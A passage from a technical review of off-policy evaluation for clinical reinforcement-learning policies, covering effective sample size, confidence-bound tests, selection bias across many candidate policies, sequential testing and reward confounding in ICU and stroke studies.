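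### Recommending only where clinicians differ

A policy that departs less from clinical practice is easier to evaluate. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents such a policy for treating low blood pressure. The researchers found 19 "decision regions" in the training data, which are groups of similar patients to whom clinicians had given different treatments. In those regions, the policy chooses between no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, and fluids with vasopressors. Everywhere else it follows usual practice.

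This raises the effective sample size in two ways. Clinicians often gave the recommended treatments, so the probability ratios stay moderate. The team also merged consecutive hours in one region into a single decision and dropped the hours outside the regions. This reduces an intensive-care stay of up to 72 hourly steps to a short sequence of decisions, so each weight is a product of fewer ratios.

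The three policies the team trained with different rewards had effective sample sizes of 705, 771 and 785. Current practice had an effective sample size of 1,000, presumably the number of stays in each bootstrap sample, since the test set contained 3,914. The learned policies had WIS scores between −0.48 and −0.30, compared with −0.67 for current practice.

The team warns that promising values do not guarantee that a treatment strategy is effective "or even safe". In the two regions with the most severe hypotension, two of the three policies recommended no treatment. The team suggests that these patients fared badly whatever clinicians did, so the algorithm estimated little benefit from treating them. An effective sample size for the whole dataset does not show how many patients support such a recommendation. A group could qualify as a decision region with as few as 11 patients for each of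 several treatments.

*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Rao and colleagues, 2025) compares policies that depart from clinical practice to different degrees. The policies choose among the one, two or three most common treatments in each kind of state, in the same proportions as clinicians. On a sepsis test set of 2,297 patients with 25 possible dose combinations, their average effective sample sizes were 64, 278 and 629, respectively. Four policies trained by reinforcement learning had average effective sample sizes between 1.7 and 19.3, even though the data covered at most 24 hours of each stay in four-hour steps.

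They also evaluated a policy that picks treatments at random. Its estimated value was 97.9 on a scale from −100 to +100, the highest of all the policies, which would mean that about 99% of patients survive. The clinicians' value was 71.6. The random policy's effective sample size was 1.6, so its estimate came mostly from one or two patients, who evidently lived.

Choosing among common treatments by their outcomes again loses much of the overlap. When the policy picked whichever of the three most common treatments had the best average outcome, its effective sample size fell from 629 to 6.9. Its estimated value rose from 75.1 to 85.3, but the middle half of the estimates across 50 random splits ran from 68.5 to 95.5.

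The next table gives the smallest rise in mortality that a one-sided 5% test would detect with 80% power at several of these effective sample sizes. To make the rows comparable, it assumes 80% survival in every study and treats the clinicians' value as known. The first row is very rough because the normal approximation fails with so few patients.

| Policy | Trajectories | Effective sample size | Detectable rise, deaths per 100 |
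|---|---|---|---|
| Sedation, Lee and colleagues | 2,531 | 3.33 | 55 |
| Sepsis, most common treatment, Matsson and colleagues | 2,297 | 64.1 | 12 |
| Stroke drugs, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* | 44,894 | 93.6 | 10 |
| Sepsis, three most common treatments, Matsson and colleagues | 2,297 | 628.9 | 4.0 |
| Hypotension, survival reward, Zhang and colleagues | 1,000 | 705 | 3.7 |

The stroke study had by far the most patients, but its test was less sensitive than those in two of the smaller studies. It cites a common rule of thumb that the effective sample size should be at least 10% of the data. But a percentage is a poor guide to power. At 10%, the smallest increase a test could detect would be 14 deaths per hundred in a dataset of 500 patients, but 1.5 per hundred in the stroke data.

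### How the effective sample size can mislead

The weights are calculated by dividing by the estimated probabilities of the clinicians' choices, so the effective sample size depends on the model of clinicians' behaviour. Suppose ten patients each had one decision, and all ten received the learned policy's choice. If the model gives each of those choices a probability of 0.5, every weight is 2 and the effective sample size is 10. If it gives one of them a probability of 0.02 instead, that patient's weight rises to 50 and the effective sample size drops to 1.8.

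Small errors also multiply over a long stay. A model that gives an action a probability of 0.4 when the true figure is 0.5 inflates the ratio by a quarter. The same error at each of 18 steps makes the patient's weight about 55 times too large. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) found that badly calibrated models, whose probabilities do not match the actual frequency of each action, could make estimates highly inaccurate even in a simple navigation task. On sepsis data, neural networks were badly calibrated, while a simpler method that looks up what clinicians did for the most similar patients was better calibrated and gave better value estimates.

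Analysts can raise the effective sample size without adding information. If the largest of the ten weights in the earlier example is capped at 2, the nonzero weights become 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the effective sample size rises from 2.4 to 3.6. The estimate varies less, but it no longer describes quite the same policy. Pei and colleagues capped the logarithms of their weights and repeated the analysis without the cap to show whether the conclusion depended on it. At their second site, they also merged the 25 dose combinations into five vasopressor levels. This makes actions easier to match, but the evaluation no longer distinguishes between fluid doses.

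Softening a deterministic policy can make the effective sample size equal the full sample size even when no patient in the data received the recommended treatment. Suppose clinicians choose the recommended one of two treatments for one patient in a thousand. A sample of 100 will most likely contain no such patient. If the softened policy gives the other treatment a probability of 0.01, all 100 patients then get the same weight of about 0.01. The effective sample size is 100 and the WIS estimate equals the clinicians' average return, so even a terrible policy would appear non-inferior. The problem is visible in the average weight, which is about 0.01 when it should be close to 1.

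Effective sample size also does not take the returns into account. When it is 100, the standard error is about 0.08 on the ±1 scale if 80% of patients survive, and 0.03 if 98% do. Dutta, Liu and Tang make this objection in *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation*, and add that the measure was designed for weighted importance sampling, so it does not describe the uncertainty of FQE. They recommend instead reporting the width of confidence intervals and using simulations to check how often the intervals contain the true value.

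FQE learns from individual steps, so it does not need a patient whose whole stay matched the policy. The Seoul data contained 42,863 six-hour steps from 2,531 admissions. But steps from one stay are not independent, and their total matters less than how often clinicians took the recommended action in each kind of state. No simple formula turns that frequency into a sample size.

For FQE or any other estimator, the analyst can plan the sample size from the interval in a pilot study, if that interval includes the uncertainty from refitting. The standard error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of patients. In the vasopressin study, the interval for the 628 held-out California patients implies a standard error of about 45 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points, the size of the team's estimate, a one-sided 5% test needs a standard error of about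 6. That would take roughly 35,000 patients, almost ten times the full California dataset. Even that could be too few, because a larger sample may contain patients with more extreme weights than any in the pilot.

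## Tests based on a lower confidence bound

An analyst who wants positive evidence before deployment can calculate a lower confidence bound on the learned policy's value and recommend the policy only if that bound exceeds the baseline. Thomas and colleagues built a learning algorithm around this rule. The user chooses a baseline $\rho_-$, such as the clinicians' average return, and an error rate $\delta$, such as 5%. The algorithm returns either a new policy or the message "No solution found".

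This rule is a superiority test. A 95% lower bound $L$ exceeds the true value in at most 5% of samples. If the learned policy is no better than the baseline, $L$ cannot exceed the baseline without also exceeding the true value, so

$$V(\pi) \le \rho_- \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr(L > \rho_-) \le \Pr\big(L > V(\pi)\big) \le \delta .$$

Suppose clinicians save 80% of patients and the estimate for the learned policy is 86%. If the standard error is 3 points, the lower bound is $86 - 1.645 \times 3 \approx 81$ and the policy passes, but if it is 4 points, the bound is about 79 and the policy fails. The policy may be just as good in the second case, but the estimate is less precise. Subtracting a margin from the baseline turns the rule into a non-inferiority test.

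### Three ways to calculate the bound

High-confidence off-policy evaluation means calculating such a bound from logged data. The versions that Thomas and colleagues compare all start from the importance-weighted returns $X_i = w_i G_i$, whose average estimates the policy's value. They differ in how far below that average they place the bound.

The first version uses a concentration inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from its expected value whatever the shape of the distribution. The simplest is Hoeffding's. If every weighted return lies between 0 and $b$, the bound is

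$$L = \bar X - b\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The margin depends on the largest possible weighted return, even if nothing close to it occurs in the data. With 1,000 weighted returns, the margin is 0.039 if they cannot exceed 1 and 3.9 if they can reach 100. A margin of 3.9 is useless when the value is a survival rate. A policy that always picks one of two equally common treatments can produce a weight of $2^{18}$, or 262,144, after 18 decisions, which would make the margin about 10,000.

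Thomas and colleagues use an inequality that depends less on the maximum. They replace every weighted return above a cap $c$ with $c$ itself and calculate the average $\bar Y$ and standard deviation $s_Y$ of the capped values:

$$L = \bar Y - s_Y\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

Capping can only lower the average, so the bound stays valid. A lower cap shrinks the last term but discards more of the return. The team uses a twentieth of the data to choose the cap $c$ and the rest to calculate the bound.

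The second version is the one-sided t-test, which Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, describe as resting on a "false but reasonable assumption", namely that the average is normally distributed:

$$L = \bar X - t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

The table compares the margins for 1,000 weighted returns and $\delta = 0.05$:

| Method | What the analyst knows or assumes | Margin |
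|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | returns between 0 and 1 | 0.039 |
| Hoeffding | returns between 0 and 100 | 3.9 |
| Capped inequality, $c = 100$ | no negative returns; standard deviation 2 after capping | 1.03 |
| Capped inequality, $c = 10$ | no negative returns; standard deviation 2 after capping | 0.26, plus any return lost to the cap |
| t-test | standard deviation 2; normally distributed average | 0.10 |

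To get a margin of 0.10 from Hoeffding's inequality with returns of up to 100, the analyst would need about 1.5 million trajectories.

The third version is the bootstrap. The analyst draws 2,000 samples with replacement from the weighted returns and averages each one. A plain bootstrap would use the 5th percentile of these averages as the bound. The bias-corrected and accelerated version (BCa) adjusts the percentile with two numbers. One, $z_0$, reflects how often the resampled averages fall below the original average, and the other, $a$, reflects skewness. With $\delta = 0.05$, BCa uses the percentile that corresponds to a normal value of

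$$z_L = z_0 - \frac{1.645 - z_0}{1 + a\,(1.645 - z_0)} .$$

If both numbers are zero, this is the 5th percentile. If both are 0.05, as they might be for returns with a moderately long upper tail, it is about the 8th, so the bound is higher.

Thomas and colleagues tested the three methods on a skewed distribution with a known mean, drawing 100,000 samples at each of several sizes from 20 to 2,000. The concentration inequality never produced a lower bound above the true mean, although the test allowed this error 5% of the time. The t-test's error rate started below 5% and approached it as the samples grew. The bootstrap's error rate stayed close to 5% throughout.

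That distribution was a gamma with a skewness of only 1.4. Weights with the same relative spread would have an effective sample size of two thirds of the data, about the same as for the hypotension policies of Zhang, Wang and colleagues. The sedation policy's effective sample size was 0.13% of the data, so the simulation is little guide to how these bounds behave with weights that uneven.

### Safe and semi-safe algorithms

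Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm safe if it returns a policy worse than the baseline with probability at most $\delta$. A safe algorithm may assume only that the data come from a stable decision process, in which future patients respond to treatment as past ones did. A semi-safe algorithm would be safe except that it also relies on a false but reasonable assumption. Their algorithm is safe when it uses the concentration inequality and semi-safe when it uses the t-test or the bootstrap.

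The concentration inequality also requires the exact probability of every logged action. A company can record these probabilities when its own software chooses which advertisement to show. Hospitals have to estimate them from clinicians' past decisions, so a bound computed from hospital records is semi-safe at best, whichever method the analyst uses.

Safety in this sense can require much more data. In Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the algorithm with the concentration inequality never changed the initial policy with 50 trajectories. It found improvements with 900, or with 400 when it took an extra precaution against overfitting. A version that used the bootstrap and collected new data as it went found improvements with as few as 50 trajectories.

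In these experiments, the algorithm wrongly declared less than 0.6% of policies safe in Mountain Car and none in two other tasks. These rates are limited evidence that the test is reliable, because the initial policies left a lot of room for improvement, and a test has few chances to approve a worse policy when the search mostly finds better ones.

### When skewed weights defeat the t-test

Suppose clinicians give treatment A to 99.9% of patients, of whom 20% die, and treatment B to the other 0.1%, all of whom die. A learned policy would choose A or B with equal probability, so 60% of its patients would die. The return is −1 for a death and 0 for survival, so the baseline is about −0.2 and the learned policy's true value is −0.6.

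A sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing nobody who received B. In such a sample, every patient has a weight of about 0.5, the average weighted return is about −0.10, and the t-test's lower bound is about −0.11. This bound exceeds the baseline, so the analyst would deploy a policy that triples mortality. The error rate is 37% instead of 5%. The bootstrap fails in the same samples because resampling cannot produce a patient who is missing from the data.

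Scoring survival as 1 and death as 0 prevents the error. The baseline is then 0.8, the estimate from the same samples is about 0.40, and the policy fails the test. Patients missing from the data add nothing to the average, so either scoring in effect gives them a return of zero. Zero is the best possible return under the original scoring but the worst under this one. Non-negative returns, which the capped inequality requires, therefore help the t-test too. The average weight would also have revealed the problem, since it was 0.5 instead of about 1.

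With non-negative returns, a few very large importance weights usually make the average weighted return too low. Most samples miss the largest values, so good policies fail the test.

### The best of many policies

These error rates apply to one policy chosen before the analyst looks at the test data. Suppose a team trains 200 policies that are all exactly as good as the clinicians, with independent errors in their estimated values. The highest estimate will on average be about 2.7 standard errors too high, and at least one policy will almost certainly pass a 5% test. In practice, policies trained on the same records have correlated errors, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

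In *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, Saito and Nomura (2024) simulated such a search. They trained policies on 1,000 records and estimated each policy's value by importance sampling on another 1,000. An adaptive search method tried 1,000 combinations of settings, such as the type of prediction model and how strongly the policy favoured the action with the highest predicted reward. The search kept whichever policy had the highest estimate so far, starting with the policy that had produced the data.

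When that original policy was good, the search ended with a significantly worse one, although its estimated value was substantially higher. When the original policy was weaker, the estimated value rose a lot but the true value barely changed. A search that found higher estimates could do more harm. When the original policy was good, random search found lower estimates than the adaptive method but ended with better policies.

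Importance sampling is unbiased for each candidate policy, but not for the one selected because its estimate is highest. Saito and Nomura show that, on average, the selected policy's estimated value is at least as high as the best candidate's true value, which is at least as high as the selected policy's own true value. They kept the validation records separate from the training records, but this two-way split did not prevent the problem. An analyst who uses the validation set to choose a policy needs a third set to test it.

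Theocharous and colleagues used three sets of users when they trained policies to recommend advertisements at Adobe. The learning algorithm's results rose and fell from one pass to the next, so they used high-confidence evaluation on a validation set to keep the best version of the policy. They reserved another set for testing.

### Splitting the data or correcting the level

Thomas and colleagues use 20% of the trajectories to find one candidate policy and test it on the other 80%. This makes the standard error about 12% larger than if they tested on all the trajectories.

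The alternative is to test every policy on all the data at a stricter level. The Bonferroni correction divides $\delta$ by the number of tests. With 200 policies, each test has a level of 0.025%, and the bound lies 3.48 standard errors below the estimate instead of 1.645. The correction therefore loses much more precision than the split, but the fifth of the data that the split sets aside may be too little to find a good candidate.

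To reduce that risk, Thomas and colleagues look for the candidate with the highest estimated value among those they predict will pass the later test. When data are scarce, they also limit how far the candidate can move from the initial policy. For example, if the initial policy chooses an action with probability 0.4, a candidate allowed to move halfway can choose it with any probability from 0.2 to 0.7. They set this limit by cross-validation within the training data.

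Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024), in *CSPI-MT*, test several candidates on the larger part of the data. Their method applies to threshold policies, which treat everyone whose score exceeds a cutoff. It has four steps:

1. Use 20% of the data to find the cutoff most likely to pass the test.
2. Add cutoffs with higher estimated gains, as long as every selected cutoff would still be expected to pass after a correction for the number of tests.
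3. Test the selected cutoffs on the other 80%, with lower bounds that hold for all of them at once.
4. Among the cutoffs that pass, choose the one with the highest estimated gain in the full dataset. If none passes, keep the baseline.

Using the full dataset in the last step preserves the guarantee. All the lower bounds hold simultaneously with the stated probability, so any cutoff that passes is acceptable.

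The correction accounts for correlation between the policies' estimation errors. Neighbouring cutoffs treat nearly the same people, so their estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction. The analyst simulates sets of estimation errors with the same correlations as in the data, finds the largest standardised error in each set, and uses the 95th percentile of these maxima as the critical value. For ten policies with correlations of 0.9, the bounds would lie about 2.1 standard errors below the estimates, compared with 2.58 under Bonferroni. The paper's pseudocode appears to have a sign error, because it subtracts a negative critical value, which raises the bounds instead of lowering them.

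The method also estimates the difference from the baseline directly. Only people whose scores lie between the old cutoff and the new one would get a different treatment, so everyone else contributes zero to that difference. A doubly robust estimator reduces the remaining variance.

Cho and colleagues compared the method with versions of Thomas and colleagues' algorithm they had adapted to estimate differences. One experiment drew samples of 25,000 from a French trial of counselling for unemployed people. The policy used age to decide who got a public programme instead of a private one, and the outcome was whether people found work within six months. At a 5% error rate, both the method and a simpler version that tests one cutoff found improvements about 50% more often than the t-test version of Thomas and colleagues' algorithm. In two simulations, both found improvements more than twice as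 often as the t-test version.

The version based on Hoeffding's inequality detected no improvements, although at least half of the cutoffs were better than the baseline. In the French data, its margin would have been about 10 percentage points of re-employment, even with 20,000 people in the test set.

Cho and colleagues also simulated a treatment that harmed everyone slightly, with treating nobody as the baseline. Choosing the cutoff with the highest estimated gain led to a worse policy more than 80% of the time. The new methods and both older ones kept the error rate below the chosen level at every level from 1% to 20%. The paper gives the sample size for this test as 2,000 in one place and 12,000 in another. The t-test therefore found more improvements than Hoeffding's inequality while keeping its error rate below the chosen level, but the simulations used single decisions in which each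 treatment had a probability of one half, so no weights were extreme.

### Selecting and testing on the same data

Splitting the data works poorly when effects are small and there are many candidate policies, because the policy that looks best in one part of the data often looks mediocre in the other. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses all the data for both selection and testing. It adds random noise to the selection, a technique from data privacy research, to keep the selection from depending too closely on individual records.

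The method calculates a lower bound for every candidate on each outcome that the company wants to protect. It adds noise to the candidate's lowest bound and compares the result with a noisy threshold near zero. Candidates whose noisy bound exceeds the threshold go on a shortlist, and the search stops once the shortlist is full. The method then recalculates the bounds without noise at a stricter error level. It picks the policy with the best estimated result on the main goal among those whose bounds are all above zero. If no policy qualifies, it keeps the baseline.

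The amount of noise determines how strict the final test must be. The selection is $\epsilon$-stable if changing one person's record multiplies the probability of any possible shortlist by at most $e^{\epsilon}$. To keep the overall error rate at $\alpha$, the final test uses the level

$$\alpha' = (\alpha - \delta)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\epsilon^2}{2} - \epsilon\sqrt{\frac{n\ln(2/\delta)}{2}}\right),$$

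where $\delta$ is now any number between 0 and $\alpha$, chosen to make $\alpha'$ as large as possible. In the experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.1 and $\epsilon$ was $0.1/\sqrt n$, which gives an $\alpha'$ of about 0.081. The shortlist held up to ten policies, with two protected outcomes each. Even a simple correction for those 20 tests puts the bounds only 2.65 standard errors below the estimates. A Bonferroni correction for two outcomes and all 2,949 candidates would need 4.15.

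The candidates were rules for sending text messages to users of a large consumer technology company. The aim was to increase user retention without raising message costs by more than 50%. The company had run a randomised experiment on about 1.2 million users, but most of those records were used to build the candidates, so about 13,000 remained for choosing and testing a policy. Cho and colleagues drew samples of different sizes from the remaining records and repeated each comparison 300 times.

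With 12,000 observations and bounds that hold at any sample size, the method found an acceptable policy in 99% of runs, compared with at most 34% for data splitting and Bonferroni. With bounds that rely on a normal approximation, its advantage was largest at 1,000 observations, where it succeeded about 50% more often than the best alternative. It never chose a policy that violated a constraint.

The advantage disappears when effects are easier to detect. In a simulation with 500 candidates and a stronger signal, the method found an acceptable policy in 19% of runs, compared with 63% for Bonferroni. On the text-message data, Bonferroni also achieved the larger gain at 4,000 observations with the normal approximation, because it could choose among all the candidates. An analyst therefore needs some idea of the signal's strength before choosing a method. Trying all of them to see which one passes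 would be another form of selection.

Data splitting with the normal approximation had a reported error rate of up to 44% when samples had 500 or fewer observations and three quarters of the data went into selection. That left at most 125 observations for the test, and Cho and colleagues expected the approximation to do badly with so few. But the 44% is a share of only the runs that returned a new policy, whereas the 10% level limits errors as a share of all runs. If splitting had returned a new policy in only 20% of runs, errors would have occurred in 8.8% of all runs, which is within the limit.

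The same distinction matters to anyone who reads that a policy has passed a 5% test. Suppose 100 teams each test one policy. Ten policies are real improvements, and each has a 50% chance of passing, so about five pass. The other 90 are exactly as good as the clinicians, and on average 4.5 of them pass by chance. Nearly half of the policies that pass are therefore no improvement.

### An insulin policy chosen from 200

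*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained to recommend hourly insulin doses during the first day after an operation. The researchers trained 200 models on 5,228 patients and evaluated them with FQE on 920 others from the same hospital. They kept the model whose 95% interval had the highest lower bound on those 920 patients, so they also used the internal test set to choose the policy.

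| Test data | Learned policy | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Internal, 920 patients | 0.0 (−0.07 to 0.06) | −1.29 (−1.37 to −1.20) |
| External, 649 patients | −0.63 (−0.74 to −0.52) | −1.02 (−1.16 to −0.89) |

The estimated advantage fell from 1.29 in the internal data to 0.39 in the external data, which came from a database covering 208 hospitals. Sampling error in choosing among 200 models can explain only a small part of the drop. The internal interval implies a standard error of about 0.033, so the best of 200 equally good models would look about 0.09 better than it is. Even after a Bonferroni correction, the lower bound would be about −0.12, far above the clinicians' returns.

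This calculation assumes the published interval is accurate. If the interval leaves out the uncertainty in the fitted FQE model, the error from selection could be larger. Part of the fall is also unrelated to the policy, because clinicians' returns were 0.27 higher in the external data.

The external result is better evidence because Desman and colleagues did not use those patients to choose the model. The policy's lower limit of −0.74 is still above the clinicians' upper limit of −0.89. But this compares a model's prediction with observed returns, so an FQE error of 0.39 would remove the whole advantage. The team also had to exclude 4,838 external patients whose drug records were ambiguous, more than seven times as many as it kept.

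### A steroid policy checked during training

*Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* applies high-confidence off-policy evaluation to 3,051 intensive-care admissions for sepsis in Amsterdam. Each day, the policy chooses either no steroids or one of four dose ranges, with rewards based on survival in intensive care. The researchers split the admissions into 2,136 for training, 610 for validation and 305 for testing.

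The team tracked the policy's 95% lower bound during training. After 200 passes through the training data, the bound exceeded the clinicians' average reward. The team also used this evaluation to select the best-performing model, which created the same problem as in the insulin study, because each check during training gave the policy another opportunity to pass the test. Calculating a single bound on the 305 test admissions after choosing a model would have avoided this.

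Few patients can have contributed much to an importance-sampling bound. The policy's choice matched the clinicians' on 59% of days in the test data, and stays averaged about nine days from the onset of sepsis. If matches on different days were independent, only about four of the 610 validation admissions would match on every day. The true number is probably higher, because some patients never received steroids and the policy usually withheld them.

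For the test set, the paper instead reports that 22.4% of the days on which the policy and the clinicians agreed belonged to patients who later died, compared with 28.3% of the days on which they disagreed. It also gives separate figures for days when the policy withheld steroids (25.9% and 32.2%) and days when it recommended them (33.0% and 34.3%). These figures are inconsistent if they cover the same days, because each overall rate should then lie between the rates for its two subgroups, but it is lower than both.

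### Testing again as data arrive

A hospital or company that keeps collecting data may want to test a policy every month and deploy it as soon as it passes. Each test gives a bad policy another chance to pass. If every test uses new data, a policy that is exactly as good as the baseline has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests at the 5% level. If each test uses all the data so far, the results are correlated and the chance falls to roughly one in six.

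In *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024) propose a framework for data that arrives in a stream. They split the data into a training set, from which the policy learns, and a test set, from which they calculate a bootstrap lower bound that determines when to deploy the policy. They aim for a probability of approximately $\delta$ that the policy performs below the baseline, and they demonstrate the framework on several tasks and on medical data.

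Thomas and colleagues also describe a version of their algorithm that repeatedly collects data, proposes a policy and tests it. The guarantee applies to each round separately. They give $2\delta$ as the limit on the probability of at least one error over several rounds, but adding up the error rates over $k$ rounds gives $k\delta$. For ten rounds with $\delta = 5\%$, the limit is therefore 50% instead of 10%.

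Thomas and colleagues recommend a variant that keeps the test data from earlier rounds and adds new data in every round. This makes the bounds tighter, but the test data then influence which policies the algorithm proposes later. They accept this because they expect the resulting bias to be small compared with how conservative the concentration inequality is. That argument is weaker for the bootstrap, which is much less conservative.

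The simplest way to limit the overall error rate is to divide it among a fixed number of tests. Ten tests at 0.5% each have a combined error rate of at most 5%. For an unlimited number of tests, the analyst can give test $k$ a level of $\delta/(k(k+1))$, because these levels add up to the overall rate $\delta$.

A confidence sequence is a series of bounds that are valid at every look. The probability that any of them is ever wrong is at most $\delta$, so the analyst can check after each patient and stop at any time. One way to construct it is to keep a running score, which starts at 1 and changes with each weighted return:

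$$S_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,1 + \lambda\,(X_i - \rho_-)\,\big], \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1/\rho_-$$

If the policy's value equals the baseline, the score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1, plays a fair game and cannot go into debt. The gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, because a higher chance would make the game profitable on average. The analyst therefore deploys the policy if the score reaches $1/\delta$, which is 20 at the 5% level. The weighted returns must not be negative, but they need no upper limit or particular distribution. Repeating the calculation for other baselines gives the lower confidence bound, which is the lowest baseline at which the score has never reached 20.

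Suppose clinicians choose between two treatments at random and 80% of patients survive. The learned policy always picks one of the two, so the weighted return is 2 for a patient who got that treatment and survived, and 0 for everyone else. With $\lambda = 0.104$, each 2 multiplies the score by 1.125 and each 0 multiplies it by 0.917. At 80% survival under the learned policy, 40% of patients have a weighted return of 2, so the average multiplier is 1. At 90% survival, 45% of patients do, and the score reaches 20 after about 600 patients on average. A single test planned in advance would need about the same number for 80% power.

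The comparison is this close only because $\lambda$ suits a survival rate of 90%. If the learned policy saved 82% of patients, the score would tend to shrink, and the policy would probably never pass despite being better than the clinicians. The analyst can adjust $\lambda$ without losing the guarantee, as long as its value for each patient depends only on earlier patients.

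## Confounding, reward design and unsupported actions

A confidence bound or p-value accounts for sampling error, the variation that comes from which patients happen to be in the data, but not for bias, the error that would remain after averaging the estimate over many samples. An analyst can therefore calculate a test correctly and still pass a worse policy.

Suppose a learned policy would cause two more deaths per hundred patients than the clinicians do, so that $\Delta = -0.02$. The records don't fully capture how ill the patients were, so the estimate of $\Delta$ is on average 0.05 too high. Its standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. The policy passes if the one-sided 95% lower bound for $\Delta$ is above zero.

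| Patients | Standard error | Worse policy passes, no bias | Worse policy passes, bias of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 2% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.2% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | almost never | almost always |

More data makes the test safer if there is no bias, but more dangerous if there is, because the bound then approaches +0.03 instead of −0.02. The results don't reveal this problem, since the p-value only gets smaller.

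### A stroke reward that carried severity

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* shows how such a bias can arise and how hard it is to trace. The data came from 44,894 patients treated for a stroke at 20 Korean hospitals since 2018. A policy chose among six combinations of statins and anti-clotting drugs, early in the hospital stay and again at discharge. The reward depended mainly on disability three months later, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The researcher divided that score by six, reversed its sign, and added a penalty for death and a small bonus for little or no disability.

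He first compared five families of learning algorithm on an earlier version of the dataset, using the same reward for each. None showed an improvement over physicians, and implicit Q-learning scored significantly lower than they did. To study the corrections described below, he then tried 14 rewards in total but used only conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of rarely logged actions.

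With the standard reward, FQE estimated the policy's value to be 0.0069 higher than the physicians' (p = 0.048), or about 0.04 points on the disability scale. Adding a penalty for patients who got worse in the first 72 hours raised the estimated gain to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

The sampling error behind these p-values is also doubtful. It was calculated as if the 15 cross-validation estimates were independent, but all 15 reuse the same patients and their training sets overlap. A standard correction for this overlap would roughly double the standard error, leaving the gain of 0.0069 about one standard error above zero. The study discusses the correction for its power calculation but doesn't apply it to the p-values.

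The researcher's main concern was the reward. Patients who arrive with a severe stroke tend to end up more disabled whatever the treatment, and physicians treat them differently. If the evaluation doesn't fully separate the effects of severity and treatment, differences that existed at admission are mistaken for treatment effects. So he trained a model to predict each patient's disability from 743 features recorded at admission, excluding treatments. The model explained 70% of the variation. Subtracting its prediction gives a reward that measures how much better a patient did than expected. For example, a patient with a predicted score of 4 and an actual score of 3 gets a reward of one sixth of a point.

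| Reward | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.0140 |
| Same, with penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0058 to 0.0145 |
| Disability minus prediction | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to 0.0077 |
| Disability minus prediction, with uncorrected penalty | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Disability and penalty, both minus predictions | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to 0.0075 |
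| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | 0.0062 to 0.0205 |
| Disability at one year minus prediction | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to 0.0040 |

The study calls the problem "reward-embedded confounding". It attributes 218.6% of the estimate's fall from +0.0101 to +0.0025 to severity in the final reward. The figure exceeds 100% because correcting the final reward alone lowers the estimate below zero.

But a reward that reflects severity does not by itself bias a comparison of two policies. Both policies start with the same patients, so subtracting a prediction $f$ based on admission data lowers both values by the same amount:

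$$\big(V(\pi) - \mathrm{E}[f]\big) - \big(V(\pi_b) - \mathrm{E}[f]\big) = \Delta$$

A perfect evaluation of a fixed policy would give the same estimate before and after the correction. The estimate may have moved because FQE was fitting the large differences in severity badly, or because the prediction used 743 features while the policy's state had only 421. The corrected reward also dropped the separate terms for death and low disability, and the policy itself changed, since its effective sample size rose from 0.21% to 2.5% of the data. The study gives good reason to distrust the gain of 0.0069, but weaker evidence about its source, because it does not separate these explanations.

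After the full correction, 0.0025 remained, or 0.015 points of disability. The researcher also estimated the effect of statins without reinforcement learning, and the same correction cut that estimate by 75%, to about 0.05 points. A direct analysis of 32,583 patients found no significant reduction in repeat strokes from any of the treatments he compared.

In that analysis, patients with atrial fibrillation who received anticoagulants had about one more recurrence per hundred than those who didn't (p = 0.019), although trials have shown that these drugs prevent strokes in such patients. The study suggests that physicians gave anticoagulants to patients with more severe strokes. If so, adjusting for the recorded factors had not removed the confounding. The comparison group was also small, with only 527 people.

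### Checking whether reweighted patients are alike

One way to look for bias is to check whether weighting makes the treated and untreated groups similar. Suppose clinicians give a drug to 80 of 100 severely ill patients and to 20 of 100 mildly ill ones. The treated group is then 80% severe and the untreated group 20%. If each patient is weighted by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they received, the 80 severe patients in the treated group count as 100, and so do the 20 mild ones. The same happens in the untreated group, so both groups become half severe and half mild. If the model of clinicians' choices estimates these probabilities incorrectly, the weighted groups will usually still differ.

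Spear, Pope and Sebire, in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied this check to the much-studied sepsis data, with 25 dose combinations and up to 18 four-hour steps. They trained their own models of clinicians' choices and compared patients who had received different treatment sequences.

Reweighting made the groups more alike for the first three steps in the training data and the first two in the test data. After that, it made them less alike than they were without weights. Considering only fluids, which reduced the choice to five doses, made the improvement last four steps in the test data. Cutting stays to five steps extended it to all five.

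The usual ways of limiting large weights gave much better results, but the improvement was not real. If the analyst caps the weights, nearly every patient reaches the cap after enough steps, so patients count nearly equally and the comparison is effectively unweighted again. Dividing the weights by their sum also fails, because there are 390,625 possible treatment sequences after only four steps. Soon at most one patient has followed any given sequence, and that patient's normalised weight is 1 whatever the model predicted.

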